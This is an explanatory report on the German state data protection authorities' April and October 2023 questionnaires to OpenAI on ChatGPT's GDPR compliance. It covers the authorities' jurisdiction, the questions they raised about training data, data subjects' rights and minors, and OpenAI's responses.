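# The German state data protection authorities' questionnaire to OpenAI about ChatGPT, April 2023

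## Why did German state authorities question OpenAI, and what gave them the power to do so?

In April 2023, several of Germany's state data protection authorities sent OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, a jointly drafted list of just over 40 questions. They wanted to find out whether ChatGPT complied with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data, in force since May 2018. Germans were then debating whether to take ChatGPT offline, as Italy had just done. OpenAI replied that summer, and in October the authorities sent a second list. Both times they requested information without ruling on anything, but they have the power to fine a company or forbid it to process data.

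Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable living person, from an email address to a remark about somebody on a web page. The GDPR calls that person the data subject. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller. It is responsible for the processing, needs a legal basis for it under Article 6, such as consent or legitimate interests, and must be able to show that it follows the rules. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* (2024), the annual report of that state's data protection commissioner, lists three places where ChatGPT involves personal data: its training material, what users type about themselves and others, and the answers it generates. People who have never used ChatGPT can therefore be data subjects too.

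The GDPR covers companies outside the EU, such as the American company OpenAI, if they offer their services to people inside it. Dieter Kugelmann, the data protection commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate, relied on that rule in LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2023* (2024), arguing that the regulation applies because ChatGPT processes personal data automatically and people in the EU can use it.

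### Italy acts first

The German inquiry followed an Italian one. On 20 March 2023, a leak at ChatGPT exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, provisionally prohibited OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Members of parliament for the AfD, a right-wing party, gave this account of the Italian events in the preface to a question to the federal government. The Deutscher Bundestag's *ChatGPT und Datenschutz* (2023) contains the question and the government's reply.

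According to LfDI Baden-Württemberg, the Garante had four main objections. OpenAI did not sufficiently explain what it did with personal data, and the Garante saw no legal basis for training the model on such data. Nothing ensured that the data were correct, and the protection of minors was inadequate. These objections concern how ChatGPT normally worked and do not depend on the leak. Because ChatGPT worked the same way in Germany, an Italian order about Italian users put German regulators under pressure to take a position.

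OpenAI had until the end of April to present remedies, and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover if it did not. It made changes, including to the age check for new Italian users, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again by 29 April. The Garante lifted the prohibition but kept its investigation open.

### Why the states are responsible

Under Section 40 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, the data protection authorities of the 16 states supervise ordinary private companies, rather than the federal government or the federal data protection commissioner. The federal commissioner supervises federal bodies and a few special sectors, such as telecommunications.

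The authorities are also independent of their own state governments. Stirböck, a Free Democrat in the Hessian parliament, asked the government of Hesse in a set of written questions (*ChatGPT und Datenschutz*, 2024) how it rated OpenAI's replies and what sanctions it planned. The interior minister, Roman Poseck, replied that the government had no powers of review. Only the Hessian commissioner may check companies' compliance with data protection law, stop unlawful processing and impose penalties, and European law bars the government from giving the commissioner instructions.

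Article 58 of the GDPR gives data protection authorities investigative and corrective powers. The questions to OpenAI fall under the investigative powers, which include ordering a controller to provide any information the authority needs for its work. An authority can then use its corrective powers to warn or reprimand the controller, order it to change its processing, restrict or ban that processing, or impose a fine.

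State authorities regularly use these powers against German firms. In 2023 Rhineland-Palatinate alone issued 48 instructions, 24 coercive payments and nine fines. HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* (2024), the annual report of Hamburg's commissioner, describes a typical case. A debt collector refused to tell a debtor what data it held on him, so the commissioner ordered it to do so within two weeks. When the firm sent only general information, the commissioner moved to collect the payment he had threatened.

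In his report for 2023, *Zweiundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz*, the Hessian commissioner, Alexander Roßnagel, conceded that enforcing the law against international digital corporations was proving very difficult, and that the authorities had achieved small successes at best with Facebook and Microsoft 365. The legal power to demand answers from OpenAI was clear enough, but it was much less clear how much a single German state could do if the answers were poor.

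### The conference and its task force

Sixteen authorities reading the same regulation can easily reach different results, and German businesses and politicians often complain that they do. To address this, the federal and state authorities agree common positions in a conference called the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK). By 2023 the DSK took decisions by majority, met weekly and had added a yearly summer retreat, but it still had no permanent office. Its chair rotates among the authorities, and Schleswig-Holstein held it in 2023, according to the contents list of that state's annual report, ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2023* (2023). Kugelmann, who led the working group on reforming the DSK, wanted a permanent secretariat and a firmer basis in federal law, and thought the government's draft fell far short of what was needed.

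The DSK can publish guidance and agree on a common position, but it cannot open proceedings against a company, compel an answer or levy a fine, because the law gives those powers to its individual members. The DSK's AI task force, which was set up in 2019 and headed by Kugelmann, therefore drafted the questions, and individual state authorities sent them, each in its own name and in its own proceedings. Kugelmann called the draft a "joint sample letter" in an interview with the newspaper Tagesspiegel, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT* summarised in English. He later wrote that the task force's work was meant to coordinate the German proceedings against OpenAI and make them uniform.

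Some people would prefer a single national regulator for AI and data protection. LfDI Baden-Württemberg defends the federal arrangement, arguing that state authorities are close to the companies they supervise and can advise them before they start processing data. That is a fair argument for a hospital in Stuttgart or a start-up in Karlsruhe, but it is hard to see how it applies to OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco.

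### Why no single European authority was in charge

German state authorities would normally have had little say over a technology company of OpenAI's size. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with a main establishment in the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where that establishment is located. Meta, for instance, has its European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads on Facebook and the German authorities can only comment and object.

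In April 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. According to Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), this meant that the GDPR's one-stop-shop, which lets a company deal with a single lead authority, did not apply. Instead, every authority with data subjects in its territory had jurisdiction. For ChatGPT, that was every data protection authority in Europe, including those of the German states. Italy had been able to act alone for the same reason. France's regulator opened a formal procedure after five complaints and Spain's opened its own inquiry, as AFP reported in The Journal's *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT*.

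So many parallel inquiries could have led to contradictory orders, and on 13 April the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national authorities coordinate, set up a task force on ChatGPT. The German state authorities could act independently only until OpenAI opened an establishment in Ireland, which it later did.

### April 2023, day by day

North Rhine-Westphalia's commissioner was the first to speak, announcing on 11 April that the DSK was coordinating a review of ChatGPT. She said that before she could assess it, she needed more information about the sources of the data, the algorithms, and any transfer of data to third parties with commercial interests. This account comes from *Mention of coordinated investigation into ChatGPT's data processing practices*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of regulatory changes.

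Three days later Lutz Hasse, the commissioner of Thuringia, issued a press release, TLfDI's *ChatGPT* (2023). It gave the same three examples in the same order, so the two offices probably worked from a shared text. Hasse added that the first step was to collect the information and evaluate it jointly, and that he would give no legal opinion during the proceedings. He thought a hasty verdict would not do justice to the importance of the matter.

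The authorities sent their letters the following week. On 19 April Hesse announced that it had required OpenAI to provide information about its data processing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*. Schleswig-Holstein published the questionnaire the same day. DataGuidance's *Schleswig-Holstein*, a notice from a legal news service, lists Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate among the authorities that had sent it. Kugelmann dates his letter to 20 April, a day later, so the authorities evidently did not all send their letters at the same time.

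Baden-Württemberg and Rhineland-Palatinate made further announcements on 24 April, recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA statement on request to OpenAI* and *Issued Rheinland-Palatinate DPA statement on request to OpenAI*. Both authorities stressed that they were coordinating with the new European task force. That day Marit Hansen, the data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, told AFP that OpenAI had until 11 June to reply (*Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT*, 2023).

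### Which states sent the list

Shortly before the letters went out, Kugelmann expected "most" of the state commissioners to send one, but only some are on record as having done so.

| State | What the authority stated | Did it question OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse | Announced on 19 April that it had demanded information | Yes |
| Schleswig-Holstein | Published the list on 19 April; Hansen confirmed the request on 24 April | Yes |
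| Rhineland-Palatinate | Kugelmann reported sending the questionnaire on 20 April | Yes |
| Baden-Württemberg | Announced on 24 April that it had requested information | Yes |
| Hamburg | Reported opening proceedings and sending questions repeatedly | Yes, but it gave no dates |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | Announced a coordinated review on 11 April | Not documented |
| Thuringia | Announced a coordinated review on 14 April | Not documented |

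The clearest case is Rhineland-Palatinate, where Kugelmann wrote that he had sent OpenAI a detailed questionnaire in a coordinated action with other state authorities, and gave the date.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) confirms that it opened its own proceedings against OpenAI, in agreement with several other states, and questioned the company more than once. The commissioner did not date the questions, but two rounds would match the lists of April and October, so it is reasonable to infer that Hamburg was among the senders of both.

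North Rhine-Westphalia and Thuringia publicly supported the review and listed what they wanted to know, but their announcements don't establish that either state wrote to OpenAI. Letters are documented from five of the 16 states, so either other authorities wrote without publicizing it or Kugelmann's forecast was too optimistic.

### Should Germany have banned ChatGPT?

This happened during a public debate about whether Germany should ban ChatGPT. Kugelmann did not rule out a ban. He told Tagesspiegel that anyone who uses personal data to train an AI system needs a legal basis, and that without one ChatGPT could not continue as before and would face a ban. But he thought the Italian order was legally "risky and on shaky ground", and he was more troubled by companies rolling out AI everywhere before anyone had established that it was lawful. Volker Wissing, the federal minister for digital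 affairs, opposed a ban. He saw great potential in generative AI and wanted the EU to finish negotiating its AI legislation by the end of the year.

Stefan Brink, Rolf Schwartmann and Axel Voss made the fullest case against copying Italy in *Offener Brief an das US-Unternehmen Open AI als Entwickler des Textroboters ChatGPT*, an open letter written while ChatGPT was still offline there. They called the Italian step premature because the regulators did not yet have a clear picture of the product, and argued that a state authority should not act on guesswork. Brink had been Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner, Schwartmann chaired a German data protection association, and Voss was a conservative member of the European Parliament working on the AI legislation.

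In their letter, the state authorities demanded to know where OpenAI's training data came from, which parameters had guided the programming, why the company processed what users typed in, how it intended to make money and who would be liable for false answers. They wanted ChatGPT to fit within existing law, and they warned that failure to answer could lead to a prohibition and fines, for users as well as for OpenAI.

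The GDPR places the burden of proof on the controller, the company responsible for the data processing. If a regulator cannot tell whether a service is lawful because the company has not explained it, that counts against the company. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, relied on this idea when it complained about missing transparency. A provisional order also has the advantage of speed. Italian users had an improved age check within a month of the Garante's order.

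The German authorities questioned OpenAI first because they needed information that only the company could supply. Hamburg's commissioner later explained that the only legal basis realistically open to OpenAI was legitimate interests, which requires weighing the company's interest against the rights of the people whose data it uses. The outcome depends on what the company has done to protect those people. A prohibition issued without that information would have been easier to challenge in court. Asking first was therefore the more careful approach, but it left the service running unchanged in the meantime.

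The AfD members asked the federal government whether it could block ChatGPT "analogously to the Italian government", and whether it planned to. They were mistaken about Italy, where an independent authority, not the government, had acted too. The federal government replied on 13 June, two days after OpenAI's deadline. It confirmed that the GDPR and the Federal Data Protection Act applied to OpenAI. It left any measure against the company to the independent data protection authorities and, where their own fields of law were involved, to other competent bodies.

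## What did the April questionnaire ask?

The ULD, Schleswig-Holstein's data protection authority, published the questionnaire in response to a freedom of information request, DataGuidance reported. According to the ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* (2024), its annual report covering 2023, the authorities wanted to understand how ChatGPT worked and what happened to personal data, both when OpenAI trained the language model and when people used the chatbot. They asked basic legal questions and several technical ones.

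The questions fell under eight headings, which Stirböck listed in German in the preamble to his questions to the Hessian government. *AI and Data Protection* (Hansen, 2023), a lecture that the head of the ULD gave in Oslo that August, has a slightly shorter English version of the list. The headings and the authorities' announcements show which subjects the authorities raised, but not how they worded individual questions. The GDPR determines what OpenAI had to show under each heading.

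The authorities asked about four activities: collecting personal data from public sources, using that data to train the model, storing it, and processing the data of ChatGPT's users. Each needs its own justification. A subscriber's contract may allow OpenAI to process their messages, but it doesn't justify using personal data copied from a stranger's web page.

### Principles of processing

Under the first heading, the authorities asked how ChatGPT complied with the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR. Article 5 requires a controller to process personal data lawfully, fairly and openly, for a stated purpose, and to use no more than it needs. The controller must keep the data accurate and secure, delete them when it no longer needs them, and account for its compliance. Baden-Württemberg's commissioner stressed this last duty when he announced his letter, saying that every provider has to explain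 how and why it processes personal data and how it protects people's rights, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The authorities also asked how long OpenAI stored personal data. A company can usually name a storage period for its customer files, but OpenAI would have needed separate answers for the text it had collected, users' conversations and the finished model. Deleting the collected text after training does not remove what the model learned from it.

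Accuracy is an equally difficult issue. Hansen told her audience that a language model is not a knowledge base, and called ChatGPT "unreliable by design" for many of the uses people were discussing. A good answer from OpenAI would have explained how it reduces false statements about real people and what it does when someone reports one.

### Lawfulness and the sources of the training data

The authorities asked OpenAI which of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR it relied on. Hesse's authority asked for the legal basis for collecting the data as well as for processing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Hessian Data Protection Authority order requesting OpenAI ChatGPT's information*.

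Most of the six legal bases don't fit the training of a commercial chatbot. OpenAI could hardly obtain consent from everyone whose name appears in a large part of the internet. The contract basis covers only people who have a contract with OpenAI, which excludes anyone who has never used ChatGPT. The bases for legal obligations, emergencies and public tasks are meant for other situations. That leaves legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f), as Hamburg's commissioner also concluded. Hansen was less ready to accept it as the standard solution and titled one of her slides "Is it always Art. 6 (1) f?"

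To rely on legitimate interests, a controller must pass a three-step test. It must pursue a lawful interest, it must need the personal data to achieve that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. The first step is easy for OpenAI, since developing a product is a lawful interest. The second is harder, because a model needs text to learn German grammar but does not obviously need the names of private individuals. OpenAI would have had to show that it could not remove the names, or that removing them would ruin the model.

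The third step depends heavily on where the data came from. "We have to know where the data comes from," Kugelmann told Tagesspiegel, according to The Decoder. A minister expects strangers to read and reuse a newspaper article about her, but a patient writing in a self-help forum does not expect the same of a post, even if anyone can open the page. To answer satisfactorily, OpenAI would therefore have had to name the types of source, say when it collected the data, and list the sites and kinds of content it left out. This information was hard to find elsewhere. When Hansen showed her Oslo audience what goes into large language models, she used an overview by Alan D. Thompson, an outside commentator.

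Some data need more than a legal basis under Article 6. Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has manifestly made public, but not legitimate interests. A program that copies web pages in bulk cannot easily determine whether a diagnosis was published by the patient or by someone else. None of the authorities' short summaries of the April list mentions Article 9, although any full answer about the legal basis would have had to address it. The October questionnaire gave it particular attention.

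In its annual report, the Hessian commissioner's office (HBDI) said it expected many providers to train their models on users' messages, because the models need a constant supply of new text. These messages often contain personal data and can reveal a great deal about the user's life. The office considered it extremely problematic if a model learned something from one person's messages and then repeated it to others. OpenAI therefore had to justify using messages to answer users and, separately, keeping them to improve the product.

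### Data subjects' rights and transparency

The third heading covered what OpenAI told people about its use of their data and how they could exercise their rights. Hesse asked for the information that OpenAI gave users about the data it collected.

Users are easier to inform than non-users. Article 13 requires a controller to inform people when it collects data directly from them, which it can do with a clear privacy notice at registration. If the controller gets the data elsewhere, Article 14 normally gives it at most a month to inform the person. It can skip the individual notice if providing one would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect people in other ways, for example by publishing the information. OpenAI had a strong case for this exception because it could not write to everyone on the internet. But people who don't use ChatGPT have little reason to look for a notice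 on OpenAI's website, so the company would have had to show how it reached them.

Articles 15 to 17 give people the right to see the data a controller holds about them, to have mistakes corrected and, under certain conditions, to have the data erased. The controller normally has a month to respond. Article 21 adds a right to object when a controller relies on legitimate interests. If someone objects, the controller must stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Legitimate interests was the only realistic legal basis for training, and if OpenAI relied on it, people could object to the use of their data. Hansen doubted that this kind of opt-out worked in practice.

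A satisfactory answer would have explained how OpenAI identifies the person making a request, where it searches for her data, what it changes and how it checks the result. These steps are routine for account data and stored conversations but much harder to apply to the model itself.

### Why a trained model is hard to correct

The HBDI explained the problem by comparing a language model with a database. A database stores a name in a particular place, where an employee can find, change or delete it. A language model contains hundreds of billions of parameters, numbers that determine how strongly its artificial neurons influence one another. Every sentence in the training text changes some of these numbers slightly. When the model writes, it uses them to calculate which word is likely to come next.

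The office gave the example of Ludwig van Beethoven. In a text about classical music, the model assigns a high probability to "Ludwig", then a very high one to "van" and to "Beethoven" after that. It can thus produce the composer's full name, although the network does not store the name as a whole anywhere. It can produce a private person's name and address in the same way if it has learned to connect them.

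This makes it unclear what OpenAI should change when someone requests correction or erasure. OpenAI cannot replace a wrong date of birth in a file, because the model produces the date from many parameters that it also uses for other things. According to the HBDI, it is usually impossible to undo the connections completely after training. Requests for access are also difficult. OpenAI can search its training text for a name, but asking the model about the person only generates another answer, which may be wrong.

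OpenAI could have described any partial remedies it used. The HBDI suggested alignment, methods that steer a model's behaviour, to stop it from repeating unlawful content. This can protect people from disclosure, but the parameters still contain what the model learned. Hansen discussed other options. Website owners can tell crawlers not to collect their pages, but this doesn't help someone whose data are on another person's site. She called the effects of removal requests unclear and described "unlearning", which aims to take the influence of particular data out of a trained model, as a matter for research. Training a new model without the data would be the most thorough solution, but no company can do that for every request.

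Hamburg's data protection commissioner later argued in a discussion paper that language models do not store personal data (HmbBfDI, 2024). On this view, keeping a model is not processing under the GDPR, and people cannot demand access to the model, or its correction or erasure. They can still make these demands about the inputs and outputs of a system such as ChatGPT. The HBDI had leaned the other way because the GDPR defines processing broadly.

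The Hamburg position is convenient because it directs requests to the places where a company can act on them. But it has met strong opposition. Pesch (2025), a legal scholar, cites several other scholars and an EDPB opinion against it. D64 (2025), a German digital policy association, argues that regulators must treat the models as processing personal data because providers bear the burden of proof and cannot show that nobody is identifiable from their models. Opinion was still divided in January 2026. In a presentation, Stiftung Datenschutz (2026), a data protection foundation, quotes one public body that does not generally treat language models as anonymous and another that thinks they always are.

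Someone who only wants ChatGPT to stop repeating a falsehood about her can make the same demand under either view, because she has rights over the output in both cases. The difference matters most to regulators. If the model itself contains personal data, an authority could conceivably order a company to delete or retrain it, which would threaten OpenAI far more than an order to install a filter.

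### Security and data protection by design and by default

Under the fourth heading, the authorities asked how OpenAI protected personal data against security risks. Article 32 requires measures appropriate to the risk, such as encryption and limits on access. In any online service, such measures should prevent failures like the March 2023 leak.

Language models pose a particular risk because users may get them to reproduce personal details from their training text. Article 25 requires a controller to build data protection into its product from the start, so OpenAI would have had to describe what it did before and during training. D64 quotes a later consultation by the federal data protection commissioner that lists several possible measures. A developer can remove duplicate texts, use anonymised text, or apply differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much any one person's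 data can affect the result.

Article 25 also covers default settings. By default, OpenAI may process only the data it needs for each purpose. If it trains on users' conversations unless they turn off a setting, it has to explain why it needs those conversations for training.

### Impact assessment

Hansen told AFP that she wanted to know whether OpenAI had carried out a data protection impact assessment, The Journal reported. Article 35 requires one when processing is likely to create a high risk for people, for instance when a company processes health data on a large scale. The controller must describe the planned processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the supervisory authority under Article 36.

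The controller must complete this assessment before it starts processing personal data. An assessment that OpenAI wrote after receiving the German letters might have been useful to the authorities, but it would also have suggested that the company was months or years late.

A general assessment of language models would not have been enough either. Pesch argues that one can assess the risks properly only for particular models, uses and groups of users. A messenger app that uses a model to transcribe voice messages is far less likely to reveal personal training data than a public language model such as ChatGPT. A thorough assessment of ChatGPT would have answered many of the other questions on the list, so it was one of the most useful documents the authorities could request.

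### Protection of children and adolescents

Hesse asked OpenAI for the minimum age for using ChatGPT, and Rhineland-Palatinate asked how the company protected children's information, as Digital Policy Alert noted. The main rule is Article 8 of the GDPR, which applies when an online service is offered directly to children and relies on consent. Children can consent for themselves from the age of 16. EU countries may lower this to 13, but Germany has not. Below the age limit, a parent must give or approve consent, and the provider must make reasonable efforts to check this with available technology.

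A satisfactory answer would have stated OpenAI's age limit, how it checked users' ages, and how it obtained and verified a parent's agreement. Checking ages is the difficult part. Asking for a date of birth is simple, but a twelve-year-old can enter a false one in seconds. Asking for an identity card works better, but the company then also collects sensitive documents from millions of adults, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of using as little data as possible. The GDPR does not prescribe a method, so OpenAI would have had to show why its choice suited the risk.

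The GDPR's rule on parental consent, in Article 8, applies only when a company relies on consent, not when it relies on a contract or on legitimate interests. Children still have some protection in those cases, because the balancing test for legitimate interests gives their interests special weight, and German contract law generally requires a parent's agreement when minors take on obligations.

An age limit does not protect children who appear in the training data. Schools, sports clubs and parents put children's names online, and these children may be too young to use a chatbot. To protect them, OpenAI would have had to exclude or filter such pages before training.

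### Transfers outside the EU

The authorities asked OpenAI to clarify its transfers of data to countries outside the EU. Articles 44 to 49 of the GDPR are meant to ensure that personal data stays protected when it leaves the EU. The easiest way to ensure this is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects data well enough.

In April 2023 no adequacy decision covered the United States. Companies that sent data there generally needed other safeguards, such as standard contracts, and the European Court of Justice had ruled that they might also need extra measures against access by American authorities. OpenAI would have had to say which data went where, who sent them and which safeguard applied. On 10 July 2023 the Commission adopted a new adequacy decision for American companies that join a certification scheme. In the HBDI's view, this solved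 the problem for the time being.

### Use by other services or companies

The last heading concerned other services and companies that use the data. OpenAI also supplies its models to businesses, which build them into their own products. Stirböck named Microsoft and SAP as examples. A person may therefore use OpenAI's technology without visiting its website.

The legal question is who counts as the controller. According to the HBDI, developers are undoubtedly responsible for training their basic models. Responsibility after training depends on the case. A company that adds its own functions may also be a controller, it may share responsibility with OpenAI under Article 26, or one of them may only process data on the other's instructions under Article 28. OpenAI would have had to explain these arrangements, say whether it used business customers' data for training, and state who is responsible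 for handling erasure requests.

### An example: one woman's illness

Suppose a woman in Kassel has never used ChatGPT. Years ago, her choir thanked her on its website for her work as treasurer and mentioned that she was stepping down because she had multiple sclerosis. The page gives her full name.

When OpenAI collects a web page containing a woman's health information, it needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and an exception under Article 9, which covers health data. She did not publish the information herself, and nobody asked for her consent, so the two most likely exceptions do not apply. OpenAI should also inform her under Article 14, or at least publish a notice, but she does not know to look for one.

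OpenAI could still remove her name before training, or leave the page out. If it does neither, the text changes the model's parameters. One mention on a little-known page may leave hardly any trace, but the model is more likely to connect her name with the illness if dozens of other sites have copied the page. The questions about design and the impact assessment concern what OpenAI did to prevent this.

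Later an employer types her name into ChatGPT. The chatbot may reveal that she has multiple sclerosis, disclosing health data that the employer could use against her. It may also invent a different illness or a criminal record. OpenAI could warn users that answers may be wrong, but the EDPB task force later found that such measures were not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle (quoted in training slides by Digitalakademie BW, 2024).

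The woman hears about the answer and asks OpenAI to erase her data. The company can delete the choir's page from its stored training text and block answers that contain her name. The block may also affect other people with the same name, and it does not remove what the model has learned. In Hamburg's view, she has no further claim regarding the model. If the model does contain her data, as the opposing view holds, the block does not complete the erasure. She can ask the choir to take down its page, but copies may survive elsewhere. To keep her out of the next model, OpenAI would probably have to store her name on an exclusion list, even though she had asked it to erase her data.

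## What did OpenAI answer, and why did the authorities ask again?

OpenAI answered the April questionnaire at the end of June 2023. Neither the company nor any of the authorities appears to have published the answers. The ULD released the questions under freedom of information law, but nobody seems to have obtained any of the answers that way. Such laws usually let an authority withhold business secrets and documents from ongoing proceedings, and a description of how OpenAI collects and filters its training data could fall under both exceptions.

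The authorities described OpenAI's replies in general terms, and OpenAI explained its position in its privacy notices and to the EDPB task force. Its public statements are a fair guide to the legal position it probably took in its letters. They don't show how detailed the letters were, and the authorities seem to have wanted more detail.

### What the authorities thought of the replies

Kugelmann gave the friendliest account, writing in the LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz annual report that OpenAI had answered cooperatively and extensively, but the authorities still had to ask for specifics. They had originally set a deadline of 11 June, so OpenAI either answered about two weeks late or had obtained an extension. Kugelmann did not complain about the timing, which makes an extension more likely.

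The ULD was stricter, judging that the replies were not yet enough for an assessment under data protection law, although the authorities could use them to draft deeper questions.

Both descriptions can be true, because a company can write many pages about its general methods and still leave out the facts a legal test depends on. Suppose OpenAI replied that it removes personal information from its training text where feasible. A regulator would still need to know what kinds of information the filter is designed to detect, how much it misses and what OpenAI considers unfeasible. Without those facts, the regulator couldn't declare the processing lawful and would have trouble defending a ban in court.

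In Hesse, the HBDI reported that its review was unfinished at the end of 2023, but that some characteristics already called for further critical questions. This goes a little further than the ULD's verdict, because it suggests that the HBDI had found something it did not like. The HBDI did not name the characteristics, and none of the three authorities reported a violation.

A second letter was a reasonable next step. The authorities could have been tougher, since the burden of proof lay with OpenAI, but the company had replied at length to questions about a new technology, including some legal questions that the regulators themselves could not yet answer.

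While the authorities were still trying to find out whether ChatGPT was lawful, German businesses and public bodies had to decide whether to use chatbots. The HBDI advised them to hold off on using an AI application until any fundamental doubts about it, for instance about its legal basis or its handling of users' data, had been resolved. The ULD recommended starting with uses that involve no personal data.

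### Legitimate interests: OpenAI's case for training

In its June 2023 privacy policy, OpenAI named its contract with users as the legal basis for providing the service and its legitimate interests as the basis for developing it, including training models. It took the same position towards the EDPB task force, whose findings appeared in May 2024 in the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*. According to the article *EU ChatGPT Taskforce*, OpenAI relied on legitimate interests to collect and prepare the training data and to train the models.

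In a help article about how it develops its models, OpenAI argued that language models help people write, program, learn and do research, and that nobody can build one without a large amount of text, most of which is already public. It also said that it does not use personal information in the training text to build profiles of people, contact them or advertise to them, and that it does not mean to affect anyone negatively. These points correspond to the three-step test for legitimate interests.

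OpenAI's public argument does little to show that it needed the personal data in that text, and a harmless intention does not determine how much harm the processing may do. But text about the world is full of references to people, and a model trained on text without names would be of little use for history or the news. How much personal information a developer can remove before the model performs worse is a technical question that OpenAI could answer much better than the authorities could.

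The critic Jarovsky, quoted in *EU ChatGPT Taskforce*, feared that regulators would not pursue the matter. She wanted the EDPB either to explain why legitimate interests works differently for companies that scrape the web, or to make them meet the GDPR's usual conditions.

OpenAI also stated in the help article that it had completed a data protection impact assessment. This publicly answered Hansen's question from April about whether it had done one, but the company did not say when it had carried out the assessment or which risks it had identified.

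### Filters, opt-outs and erasure

OpenAI said that it wanted its models to learn about the world, not about private individuals. To that end, it said, it used only freely accessible web pages, leaving out material behind paywalls and on the dark web. It filtered out sites that mainly compile personal information, along with hate speech, adult content and spam, and removed personal information from the training text where feasible. It said it also trained the finished models to refuse requests for private information about people.

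Such a filter would catch a people-search site that lists addresses and relatives. It would probably let through the Kassel choir's website that mentioned its treasurer's illness, because the site does not mainly compile personal information. Whether OpenAI would have removed her name at the next stage depends on what "where feasible" means, and the company gave no public figures.

On 25 April 2023, a few days after the German authorities sent their letters, OpenAI introduced a switch that let users turn off their chat history. Turning it off also kept new conversations out of the training data, though OpenAI still stored them for 30 days so that it could check them for abuse. Users who wanted to keep their history could object to training through a separate form. OpenAI argued that real conversations make the models more accurate, safer and better at solving users' problems, and that users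 can easily opt out.

The weak point in OpenAI's argument is that it trained on private users' conversations unless they objected. But since March 2023 it had left the data of business customers who used its programming interface out of training unless they agreed. OpenAI could therefore run its service without training on everyone's messages, which makes it harder to argue that it needed them. It could reply that it can do without the business data because private users supply so much.

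False statements about people were the hardest problem. OpenAI acknowledged in its privacy policy that the words ChatGPT predicts are not always the most accurate. People could request a correction, but OpenAI might not always be able to make one, given the technical complexity of its models. In that case, they could ask the company to remove their personal information from ChatGPT's output. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the EDPB task force describing this as a suggestion to switch from correction to erasure.

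The HBDI tried out this kind of prediction in its own annual report by having ChatGPT write a paragraph about the data protection issues that AI raises. It disclosed this only at the end of the chapter. The paragraph confidently described what the HBDI had done that year, although ChatGPT had no information about its work. The HBDI found the description largely true, because it was so general that it could hardly be wrong. The same method can do real damage when the subject is more specific, such as a person's criminal record.

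OpenAI's offer has some merit. A man whom ChatGPT falsely calls a fraudster mostly wants it to stop, and the company can block an answer much faster than it can retrain a model. But correction and erasure are separate rights under the GDPR, and some people need correction. A doctor or a candidate for office may want ChatGPT to give her correct details, and gains little if it refuses to mention her at all. Global Relay took complaints in Poland and Austria as signs that people could get false information suppressed but not corrected.

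### The October questionnaire

In October the authorities, again coordinated by the DSK AI task force, agreed on a second list of 79 questions, almost twice as many as in April. According to Digital Policy Alert, Hesse announced on 24 October that it had sent OpenAI a second order to provide information (*Hessian data protection authority investigation into OpenAI ChatGPT's data processing practices*), and Rhineland-Palatinate announced its own request two days later (*Rheinland-Palatinate data protection authority investigation into OpenAI ChatGPT's personal data processing practices*).

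Kugelmann justified the new round of questions by the need for transparency, according to *Datenschutzbehörden nehmen ChatGPT gründlich unter die Lupe* (2023), a newsletter article by the law firm Loschelder on the October announcements. He argued that AI must be comprehensible and explainable so that people can control it and measure it against society's norms and values. As in April, the authorities wanted to know whether ChatGPT processed personal data lawfully, but they now concentrated on special categories of data, data subjects' rights and the measures OpenAI took during training.

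OpenAI's replies have not been published, so nobody outside the proceedings can match each new question to a missing answer. But the authorities' explanations and OpenAI's public position make it easy to understand why the authorities chose these subjects.

The authorities singled out special categories of data, such as health, religion and race, according to IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023), a notice from an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI would have needed an exception under Article 9 for these data even if the authorities had accepted all its arguments about the usefulness of language models.

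OpenAI could avoid part of the problem by removing such data before training, so the quality of its filters became a legal matter. According to Loschelder, the authorities wanted to know whether ChatGPT reliably recognises personal data and how it ensures lawful processing. Software can find an email address by its form, but health information can be harder to detect. A sentence about a woman who left a committee "after her third round of chemotherapy" names no disease, so a filter has to recognise that it concerns her health and that a reader could work out who she is. Filters for web pages also don't catch the sensitive information that users type into the chatbot about themselves and others.

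The authorities asked about data subjects' rights to access, correction and erasure, and in particular whether OpenAI put these rights into practice. OpenAI had described forms and an email address for requests in its privacy notices, but a regulator also needs to know what happens after someone sends a request. Even if OpenAI removes a name from ChatGPT's answers, it may keep the name in its stored training text and use it again for the next model. It may also refuse a request because it can't verify who sent it, or because it considers the person a public figure. OpenAI's offer to erase what it could not correct also raised the questions of how often correction failed and who decided that it had.

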